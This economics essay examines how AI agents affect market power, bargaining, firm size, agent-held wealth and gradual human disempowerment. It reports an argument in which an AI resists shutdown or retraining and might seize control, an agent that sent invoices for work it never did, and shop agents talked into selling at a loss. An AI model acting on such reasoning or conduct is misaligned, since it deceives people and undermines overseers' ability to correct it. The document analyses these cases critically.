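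In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed an antitrust case against Kodak to proceed even though Kodak had plenty of competitors in photocopiers. Customers who already owned a Kodak machine could get parts only from Kodak, and replacing the machine was expensive, so Kodak might still have had a monopoly over them. A deployer tied to one host's agent could make a similar argument. But lower courts have since read the decision narrowly, especially where customers knew the conditions when they bought. That may weaken the deployer's argument, because hosts publish their conditions, including the right to change prices at 14 or 30 days' notice.

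## What deployers earn once their rivals have agents too

A deployer can lose most of what its agent earns even if its host never raises its prices, because its rivals can rent the same agent. In the earlier example with several competing hosts, the support firm's share fell from $29,000 a month to $2,000 once the other firms had agents too.

### Early adopters and late ones

The firm's lead is worth $27,000 a month for as long as it lasts. If the agent costs $100,000 to set up, the firm needs a lead of nearly four months to earn that back. Firms that follow gain less because prices are already falling, but they still have to adopt agents. Once the price reaches 30 cents a ticket, a firm whose staff cost $3 a ticket loses $2.70 on every ticket it answers. By then, a support firm needs an agent to stay in business, but having one brings no extra profit.

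The other side of the market also adjusts. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated car-rental markets in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. Half the renters got an assistant that could cancel a pre-ticked extra. With the companies' prices fixed, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. When the companies could respond, they raised their daily rates, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken taxis, and the new prices barely changed this part. Renters without assistants paid 38 cents a day more on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

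The simulated renters read the small print on 82% of days, which hardly any real customer does, so the dollar amounts mean little outside the simulation. But it seems plausible that, as in the simulation, sellers could win back much of what assistants save people on their bills, though not what people gain from getting things done that would otherwise go undone.

Prices may not fall as expected if agents also set them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had pairs of pricing agents sell identical goods, as in Bertrand's argument. Agents that set a new price every period, after seeing both sellers' recent prices, kept prices well above cost. When agents worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, their prices moved towards cost if they competed with copies of themselves. In some mixed pairs, one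 agent held a high price and the other stayed just below it, both above cost. Whether agents compete may therefore depend on how deployers set them up.

But high prices are easier to sustain with two sellers than with many. In the support business, a newcomer that saw a large margin could rent an agent and undercut everybody. Prices would stay high only if some barrier kept newcomers out, and the profit would then go to whoever owned that barrier.

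### What rivals can't rent

In 1986, the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose out to imitators. One of his examples was EMI, the maker of the CT scanner. Garicano and Saa-Requejo blame EMI's fall on the cost of staying ahead, but Teece put more weight on its lack of the training, support and repairs that hospitals needed, which its competitors were better placed to provide. Teece called such things complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to make money from an invention. If the invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to the owners of complementary assets that are hard to copy.

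A rival can copy a hosted agent just by opening an account. The table lists what a deployer might have that its rivals can't get that way.

| Asset | Why a rival with the same agent can't match it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and brand | Shoppers go back to a shop they trust without comparing others | Shoppers' own agents compare every shop every time |
| Data | The agent can consult years of the shop's own orders and returns | A better model needs less of this history |
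| Licences | Only a licensed firm may do the work | The government issues more licences |
| Land | Only one café can have the corner by the station | Customers order online instead |
| Organisation | Staff know how to get a new procedure approved and working | Agents write this knowledge down and others copy it |

Some deployers rent the scarce asset they depend on, such as a good location. Suppose agents save every café $1,000 a month on paperwork, and the price of coffee near the station stays the same because there is room for only one café. When the lease runs out, the landlord can raise the rent by up to $1,000 a month, since any other café owner with an agent would pay it. The landlord can therefore end up with the savings even though the café owner directs the agent.

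Software companies can be in the landlord's position too. An agent is worth much more if it can reach a firm's accounts, its bank and its customer files, and the companies that run those systems decide which agents may connect and on what terms.

### Access, quality and number

So far we have assumed that every rival can rent the same agent. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can fail. People may be unable to get an agent at all, may have a worse one, or may be able to run fewer of them. To get an agent, people need access to a model and somebody who can connect it to tools and direct it. An agent's quality includes its speed, reliability and temperament, but Sharp and colleagues think intelligence and the use of tools matter most. Cheaper inference could close the gap in intelligence without narrowing the gap in tools.

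How much a firm gains from running more agents depends on the task. If each agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem, their attempts are independent, and a correct answer is easy to recognise, ten agents have a 97% chance of solving it, and a large firm with a thousand can hardly do better. If each agent has only a 1% chance, ten agents solve the problem about 10% of the time and a thousand almost always do. Extra agents therefore help most in difficult searches, such as looking for a new drug, and very little in answering customers. They help less than these figures suggest when they all run on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which varied teams of agents did better than larger groups of similar ones.

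Sharp and colleagues think agents could lower barriers to entry if capable ones become widely available and inference keeps getting cheaper. A start-up could then run operations that used to require many employees. Agents could instead favour large firms if those firms' private data improves their agents, and better agents attract customers who supply more data. Large firms could also use far more agents than their rivals to automate work and develop products.

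Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. This seems likely, and it would suit the shoe shop better than a small drug company. The shop will soon need only a basic agent to answer questions about parcels, while the drug company can always use more and better agents to search for new drugs.

### When strong agents bargain with weak ones

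Differences in quality show up most directly when agents haggle over a price, since every dollar one side gains comes from the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree. The study compared DeepSeek-R1 with three weaker models to measure how much money a weak agent loses. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers got 7–14% less than a strong seller, or 9.5% less on average. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid only 1–2% more than a strong buyer.

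Those percentages refer to the sale price, and a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage because its costs don't change. If goods cost the seller 70% of the usual price, selling them for 9.5% less cuts the profit by nearly a third. Weak agents also failed to follow their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest, went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. These models are old now, and the experiment had no human buyers or sellers who could have noticed a bad deal.

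Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for them for a week without checking back. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. These gaps are far larger than what weak buyers lost in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because used belongings have no list price to bargain from.

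The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But nobody lost money to a better agent, because people exchanged goods for only one market, in which everyone had Opus. Larger losses might have been easier to notice.

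In a larger trial, a more capable agent didn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest group never did. But how the two sides split the gains depended more on which company made the model than on how capable it was. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the other companies' best models.

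Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for how much it would lose through delay. This patience setting, which deployers can choose, accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. In Project Deal, telling an agent to haggle hard made no clear difference, but the two instructions aren't equivalent. The patience numbers were part of the bargaining problem and both agents knew them, while Anthropic's employees were mostly asking for a style of negotiation.

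A better agent gives one side an advantage in bargaining, but the other side can usually buy it too. On a $200,000 purchase, a price difference of even 2% is $4,000, which pays for a lot of inference, so both sides have a reason to rent the best agent available. On a $20 purchase, a frontier agent might cost more than it saves. The people most likely to keep losing are those who don't know they are losing and those who can't get the best agents because developers have kept those agents off the market.

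*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies for inequality between agents: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Neither is likely to be easy, according to the paper. It also suggests that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users, and leaves open whether unequal agents would create worse inequality than already exists.

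### Hayek's knowledge problem

Bargaining divides the gains between firms, but agents may also change the size of firms. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will wait for a delivery and which supplier has spare stock this week. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and it would be out of date by the time it reached a planner.

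Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the same argument to firms. Their case for letting a café manager own her café weakens once AI has turned her local knowledge into data, and weakens further if AI lets the head office use much more data.

The head office's greater capacity changes their earlier condition for when central ownership is certain to produce more. Suppose a chain has N shops, and its head office can process information from only K of them. As before, λ is the factor by which a manager's effort yields more under joint direction, and α is the share of the yield she could get alone. If the shops are alike, central ownership produces more in total whenever

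λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)].

With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, joint direction must make effort about 4.8 times as productive if the head office can follow 25 of them. If AI lets it follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough, which ordinary savings from shared buying and planning might achieve.

Head offices were already taking decisions away from shops before AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart connected all its stores to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

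The model's main weakness is its assumption that only the head office gets better at processing information. A café owner can now rent an agent that forecasts demand, checks leases and compares suppliers, which are some of the reasons to join a chain. In the formula, such an agent raises α, which makes central ownership harder to justify. If agents working for separate cafés can also arrange joint purchases, λ falls as well, because the cafés can get some of the benefits of a chain without a common owner. Hosted agents already spread some of a head office's knowledge outwards, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that decentralised ownership becomes more practical if that knowledge can spread.

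They discuss several other forces that could keep decisions local:

- People may stay better at handling rare cases, physical work and reading other people's moods.
- Distance can make central control too slow. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, and in financial trading even milliseconds count.
- Contracts between machines can't cover every situation either, so an agent on the spot may need the right to decide.
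- Competition law can stop firms from merging, and privacy law can stop them from pooling data. People may also insist on a human judge or doctor.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions will cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. In their slides for a 2025 workshop, they reply that the objection about human skills contradicts the workshop's premise that AI could do all cognitive work. That reply is fair for such AI, but the objection still applies to the agents firms can rent today.

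They also cite studies in which a single agent beat a team of agents, which might be a reason to prefer one central decision-maker. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which teams did better. The results probably depend on how well the team shares its work. These experiments compare ways of organising software on one task, so they don't show whether a chain of cafés should have one owner.

### Firm size and new firms

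Large American firms have gained market share for decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite figures showing that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5–8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, more in sales than in staff.

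These figures support the idea that better information technology favours large firms. But the change also had other causes, including the spread of big-box chains and private-equity firms buying up small businesses to combine them. Nearly all of it also came before firms could rent a capable agent, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a small firm can rent the same technology as a large one.

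For the period since then, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer mostly anecdotes. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts billion-dollar companies with one employee. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in 2025, and the shop failed to make a profit. A co-founder of Gamma, a young AI company, describes a product manager who built an analytics system instead of asking a data team for one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count start-ups like this as centralised organisations because a few generalists make all the decisions. Each firm is centralised in that sense, but if thousands of them took business from large firms, the industry would become less concentrated.

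Evidence on jobs is only slightly more helpful. Sharp and colleagues cite studies showing that hiring for junior roles has declined in the industries most exposed to AI, while senior employment has held steady or grown. That could mean smaller firms, or large firms with fewer beginners. Most of this evidence also predates agents that can do a whole job.

It's more useful to track small firms' share of sales and how many new firms survive once rivals have copied them than to count new firms alone. If agents helped 100,000 people start one-person firms, and each firm took in $50,000 a year, their combined sales would be $5 billion, less than Walmart sells in a week.

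### An economy of 22 agents

*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) directly measured concentration among agents on AITRAP, a platform launched in October 2026 where agents add steps to one another's reasoning and earn credits. Across the platform's 22 agent accounts, the Gini coefficient of activity scores was about 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.72.

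This proves very little about AI and wealth. The scores measure activity on one website over nine days, and the interval runs from moderate to extreme inequality. The coefficient is 0.745 when calculated from the number of reasoning steps each agent produced instead of from scores. Some seats may belong together, and merging them raises the coefficient for scores to 0.625. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform.

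Within six days, the top four agents' share of activity fell from 97% to 49%. Over those days, the platform changed its taxes, its rewards and how some agents chose their next step. These changes came too close together to separate their effects, and something else may have caused the drop. The top ten agents still had at least 92% of activity afterwards, so most of the other twelve had very little.

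### Whether equal agents lead to conglomerates

There is an argument that firms would grow very large even if everyone had equally capable agents. Suppose everyone with money hands it to an equally good agent and asks for the highest return. The agents soon find the same opportunities, and those who moved early hold the best ones. Some of these are in markets that are nearly impossible for a newcomer to enter, such as advanced chipmaking. A company of agents can also grow without becoming slow and careless the way human companies do, because it can make more copies of its best manager. The fastest-growing company therefore keeps buying into the next-best market until one conglomerate owns nearly everything.

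The point about management is the strongest part of the argument, because overstretched managers do limit how far companies can grow. But copies of an agent don't entirely remove that limit. A thousand copies that see different information may make conflicting plans, which somebody has to reconcile. If they all run on one model, they can also make the same mistake in every market at once.

The argument is weaker for takeovers. Suppose two firms are worth $1 billion each, but would be worth $2.1 billion together because they could share costs. If the seller's agent is as capable as the buyer's, it knows this too and will ask for about half of the extra $100 million. The seller's owners then leave with about $1.05 billion in cash or shares, and neither group of owners has gained on the other. To get ahead, the buyer needs a better agent, better luck or an asset that nobody else has, and the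 assumption of equal agents rules out only the first.

A chip factory could be such an asset. It would still earn less than a complete monopoly, because other agents could pool their clients' money and build a rival if its prices rose too far. Competition authorities could also block the mergers, though a very large company might gain enough political influence to stop them.

Weaker agents might also stop buying from the strongest ones. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed amount of money circulating among agents, each of which cares about what it can buy in the long run. With two agents, if A buys everything from itself and B buys everything from A, A eventually holds all the money. If A starts buying everything from B instead, each ends up with half. A therefore benefits from switching only if what it buys from B is worth at least twice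 as much per dollar as what it bought from itself. With three or more agents, weak agents buy nothing from far stronger ones in some outcomes.

This would leave a conglomerate with fewer customers, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions that the total amount of money never changes and that each agent always spends the same fractions of what it has. In a real economy, a shoe shop that rents an agent worth 50% more than it costs is better off, and its owner has no reason to care where the fee goes next. People who wanted to trade only among themselves would also need land, energy and chips, which the conglomerate might already own.

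Even if a single conglomerate emerged, one person might own it, or a hundred million people might own it through their pensions. Its income would reach far more people in the second case, but a few managers or their agents could control it in both.

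## When agents hold money themselves or owners stop directing them

Even a conglomerate that owned nearly everything would have shareholders. A more extreme worry is that some wealth would have no effective owner. Agents might earn money and keep it, or people might keep legal title to their wealth while agents came to make every important decision about it.

### What an agent would need to keep its earnings

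To keep money for itself, an agent would need a way to pay and be paid, a way to buy computing power, a legal holder of title, and some assurance that it will stay switched on. Each of these still depends on a person or company.

| What the agent needs | Who stands behind it today |
|---|---|
| Means of payment | Whoever opened the account, and the bank or card company |
| Compute | Whoever signed the host's contract, and the host |
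| Legal title | Usually the deployer, since an agent can't own anything |
| Continued operation | Whoever pays the bills, and any company that can stop the agent |

In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand the business around a small phone app. The experimenters gave it a bank account holding $250 and a virtual card with another $100. The agent could spend this money only because people had opened the accounts and funded them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more cautious arrangement, in which Claude ran an office shop but had no payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

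Cryptocurrency only partly changes this. Whatever holds the secret key to a wallet can spend its contents, so software can make payments without a bank account. But holding the key does not make an agent the owner of the money, just as a till does not own the cash inside it. Most landlords, employees and wholesalers also want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into it generally have to verify their customers' identities.

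Paying for compute also limits how fast an agent could save. An agent that took in $1,000 a month and paid its host $900 for tokens would have $100 left for savings and all its other expenses.

### Legal title to an agent's earnings

American law, like that of other major economies, doesn't recognise an AI system as a person, so the system can't own property, sue or be sued. Idaho and Utah have also passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. When a shop's agent sells a pair of shoes, the money belongs to the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to make a contract that no human has reviewed, and the contract binds whoever uses the software.

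People and companies are also responsible for their agents' debts and mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Liability is less certain when an agent does something its deployer could not have expected. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for events they could neither foresee nor control. Agency law normally binds an employer only to what a human agent does within the authority the employer gave. Neither rule fits an AI agent given an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million". A deployer may therefore have a stronger claim to unexpected profits than other people have to compensation for unexpected losses.

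Hadfield and Koh set out two ways to close this gap. A government could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be legally responsible for everything the agent does. Or it could make agents legal persons, as governments have done with corporations. Agents would then need assets in their own names so that courts could collect damages from them.

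The law rarely leaves property without an owner, even when the original owner disappears. American states take over bank accounts that have gone unused for some years and hold the money for whoever can prove a claim. In England, the assets of a dissolved company pass to the Crown. An agent could keep spending from an account that everyone had forgotten, but only because no one had noticed whose money it was.

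### Companies run by software

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already allow a company with no human owners. A limited liability company can adopt almost any management rules, including a rule that it will do whatever a program decides. If such a company could continue without members, it would hold title to its property, but the program would control that property in practice.

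Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes don't support this reading. The model law on which many states base their rules normally dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), warning that nobody could punish such a company for its crimes and that states might permit it because they compete for company registrations.

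Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed software to manage companies, but the law is written for companies that have members, and it requires each company to keep a registered agent in the state. Even if its members pay little attention to the company, they still own it, and a creditor or a court can still find somebody to deal with.

### The case for letting AI systems own property

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue on safety grounds that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They think that without these rights, humans and a powerful AI with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. Humans would attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI would attack by taking control from humans.

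The table gives invented payoffs, with the humans' result first.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Humans attack | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides attack, and each gets 1 when it could have had 2. Salib and Goldstein's remedy is trade. If trade gives each side an extra g while peace lasts, each gets 2 + g from peace. A side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 3, so peace is better when g is more than 1. An AI without property or enforceable contracts couldn't trade like this, because humans could take back whatever they had paid.

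Trade doesn't remove all the danger even in this example. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights help only if each side also trusts the other to value them.

A more serious problem arises if the AI becomes much stronger. The payoff from attacking might then be 10, and few human goods or services would be worth that much to the AI. It would also have little reason to respect rights that humans could no longer enforce. The argument therefore works best for AI systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people.

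Lawmakers who gave AIs property rights would also have to define the owner. A host may run a thousand copies of a model in the morning and none at night, and a developer may replace the model within months. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the copies share one account and whether the new version inherits it. A developer might have less reason to build an AI that keeps its own earnings, unless the law gave the developer a share.

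Such rights would deliberately create money that no person or firm directs, which the rest of the law prevents. This wouldn't necessarily make people poorer. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats money as one form of power and asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it. An AI that earned $1 million by curing a disease could leave everybody better off. But if AI systems came to hold most of the money, they could outbid people for land and electricity, which are in limited supply.

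### Works without a human author

Some of what agents produce already has no owner, because copyright in most countries requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. The US Copyright Office considers writing a prompt generally not enough to make someone the author, but a person can claim copyright in what they add, select or rearrange.

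Suppose a publisher spends $500 on an agent that writes a gardening guide, and 1,000 gardeners would each get $30 of value from it. With copyright, the publisher can charge $20 and keep $19,500, while the gardeners keep $10,000 of value. Without copyright, anyone may copy the guide. If copies cost 10 cents and rivals compete, the price falls to about 10 cents, the gardeners keep $29,900 of value, and the publisher loses nearly all of its $500.

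A publisher that expects this may not commission the guide, which is the usual argument for copyright. That argument weakens as agents become cheaper. If the guide cost $5 to write, a gardening club might pay for it and give it away.

Hosts' contracts leave an agent's output to the customer, but if no copyright exists in that output, the customer has nothing to enforce against a stranger who copies it.

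Value spreads this way only when others can get hold of the work. A shop that puts an agent's drawings on its website exposes them to copying, but a bank can keep an agent's trading program on its own servers, where trade-secret law protects it against theft. Copyright rules also differ by country. British law has protected computer-generated works since 1988 and treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create them as the author. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023 because the user had made enough choices in producing it.

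### Agents that ran businesses

Whether agents could build up wealth also depends on whether they can make a profit. In the first phase of Project Vend, staff talked the shopkeeping agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a web browser, customer records and constant access to what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A second agent that acted as manager was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

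Customers could still manipulate the improved shop. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of more than $1,000 in offices and newsrooms after users persuaded the agent to give away stock. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

Andon Labs, the start-up that built the vending machines with Anthropic, has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge of a San Francisco shop with a budget of $100,000. By September $60,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs signed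 a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which commits it to $270,000 in rent regardless of sales.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first few weeks the café sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspected that Mona had forgotten its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten customer purchases on most days, and that on many days the tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

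Newer models did no better at starting businesses from nothing. In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three models each start five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, and run them for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The table uses figures from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
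|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. Claude found customers but spent too much on advertising to get them. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while human-run businesses typically manage about 4%. Its average sale brought in $63, so even if its products had cost nothing to make, it could have paid only $1.08 a click without losing money. At the human rate, it could have paid $2.54. One of its businesses, which printed funeral programmes, took in $338 and still lost $503.

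These losses leave out compute, which can be the largest cost. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours. They used about $2,800 of inference and spent $360 on everything else, so nearly nine-tenths of the total spending went to the companies running the models. One agent sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters cancelled them.

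Agents may still be able to run a business. Few people could make a new company profitable in three days either, and Andon Labs' shop and café have to cover rent and wages that a vending machine doesn't. By Andon Labs' own account, summarised in technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, the best models could run vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a year of running vending machines with an average of $15,515. Finding real customers seems to be much harder than serving simulated ones.

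The agents in these trials also had less independence than the publicity suggests. SFGate's reporter found that people had to approve Luna's decisions, although Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that humans reviewed the case and carried out the dismissal. Any profit the shop makes will belong to Andon Labs or a company it controls.

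### Trade among agents that need to earn

Agents might build up something like wealth among themselves if their ability to keep acting depended on it. Zhang and Shang (2026) tested this in *AI Agent Economics* using 24 small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called the model. An agent that reached zero stopped permanently, so one that never gained energy would last less than 13 days. Each day brought three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only a correct solution created new energy. Nobody told the agents to trade, lend or cooperate.

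In a separate world with no puzzles, the agents talked and voted but never gave one another energy. Agents in the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, made 86 energy transfers, including loans. In 34 of those transfers, the recipient didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Some agents also promised access to work in return for votes.

Zhang and Shang then varied the power of election winners. In half of the 12 worlds the winner assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the system assigned them at random. Inequality was 0.085 higher when the winner assigned them, on an index that averages the Gini coefficients of assigned work and energy. Most of the difference came from inequality in energy. Winners gave themselves more work, but fewer puzzles went unassigned and the longest periods without work were shorter.

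When Zhang and Shang made energy worthless by letting agents continue without it, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds, but agents still competed over who assigned the work. This suggests that power over scarce work can matter to agents even when saving doesn't.

The experiment was small, with four or twelve worlds and two families of models, and the agents' reasons may have come from human writing in their training data. The agents' wealth also existed only because Zhang and Shang wrote the rules that made energy useful. Outside a simulation, cloud companies and banks have much of the power to set such rules for agents.

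### Open and sealed agent markets

Agents increasingly trade with other agents, and the rules of those markets affect who can use the proceeds. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies these markets by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. The examples in the table are illustrative.

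| | Sealed off | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market whose credits buy nothing outside it | A market with its own currency and a supervised exchange |
| Spontaneous | Agents swapping favours that nobody can cash in | Agents trading with anyone through ordinary accounts |

Tomašev and colleagues would prefer a designed market with some insulation, but they expect a large, open one to arise by default as businesses and people each connect their agents for their own reasons. No single party can then close it, because its openness depends on what everyone does.

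In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way and is paid in an agent currency, which it can later spend on something its own user cares about more. If the currency works only inside the market, a better agent gets its user better holidays, but if it converts into dollars, a better agent can also make its user richer. An agent that earned 1,000 more credits a day than its rivals, at a cent each, would bring its owner an extra $3,650 a year, which could buy shares, land or a still better agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that differences between agents could increase inequality quickly because agents can negotiate far more often than people.

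Openness also determines who bears the losses when something goes wrong. In May 2010, automated trading worsened a crash that wiped about $1 trillion off American share values in roughly 15 minutes, though prices soon largely recovered. A similar crash in a sealed market would destroy only credits, but in an open one it could empty the accounts of people who didn't know their agents were trading.

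A completely sealed market would be useless, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because agents have to buy things that people make. Someone therefore has to decide how to run the exchange between the two economies. A daily limit on converting money between them would slow both a crash and the build-up of fortunes, but it would also give whoever set the limit much control over other people's money.

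### Owners who keep title and stop deciding

Humans could stop directing wealth even if no agent owned any. Suppose the owner of the shoe shop can check 50 of her agent's decisions a day and overrules one in ten of those she checks. If the agent makes 100 decisions a day, she changes 5% of them, but if it makes 5,000, she changes only 0.1%. She could hire people to check more, but a rival that didn't would have lower costs.

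This calculation exaggerates her loss of control, because one instruction can govern thousands of decisions. If she tells the agent to stop selling leather and it does, she is still in charge. A better test is whether the business would behave differently if she wanted it to. She fails that test when she no longer understands the business well enough to know what to ask for, or when she relies on the agent to tell her whether it has obeyed.

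Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply this idea to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Votes and consumer choices help, but they have had this need behind them.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles. Companies and governments that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
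3. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and less to withhold by striking or resigning. More production goes to customers other than households, such as other companies run by AI.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws let them replace people faster.
5. In the end people can't reverse the process, even though no AI system seized power and each may have followed its instructions.

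Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains the part about governments with the idea of a rentier state, which lives on oil money and so has less need to please its taxpayers. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might likewise have less need to please its citizens. Some oil states are harsh and others, such as Norway, are very democratic, so the source of revenue doesn't by itself determine how a government treats its citizens. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

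Critics dispute several steps of this argument. One objection is that if AI systems are honest and do what their owners want, owners can ask them whether they are losing control and how to keep it, without having to understand every decision. Kulveit and colleagues answer that most AI will work for companies and governments, which may put their own growth ahead of the interests of the people who formally own or elect them. An honest agent that works for a company's management is of little help to its shareholders.

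Some critics think it more likely that a small group would keep its power while everyone else lost theirs. Step 3 fits this outcome just as well, since it explains why workers would lose influence but not why the owners of capital would. Others reply that AI adds nothing new because large organisations have always had interests of their own, but past organisations had to employ people, who could refuse to cooperate. A few commenters suggest that a peaceful transfer of control to AI might be good if judged without favouring any species.

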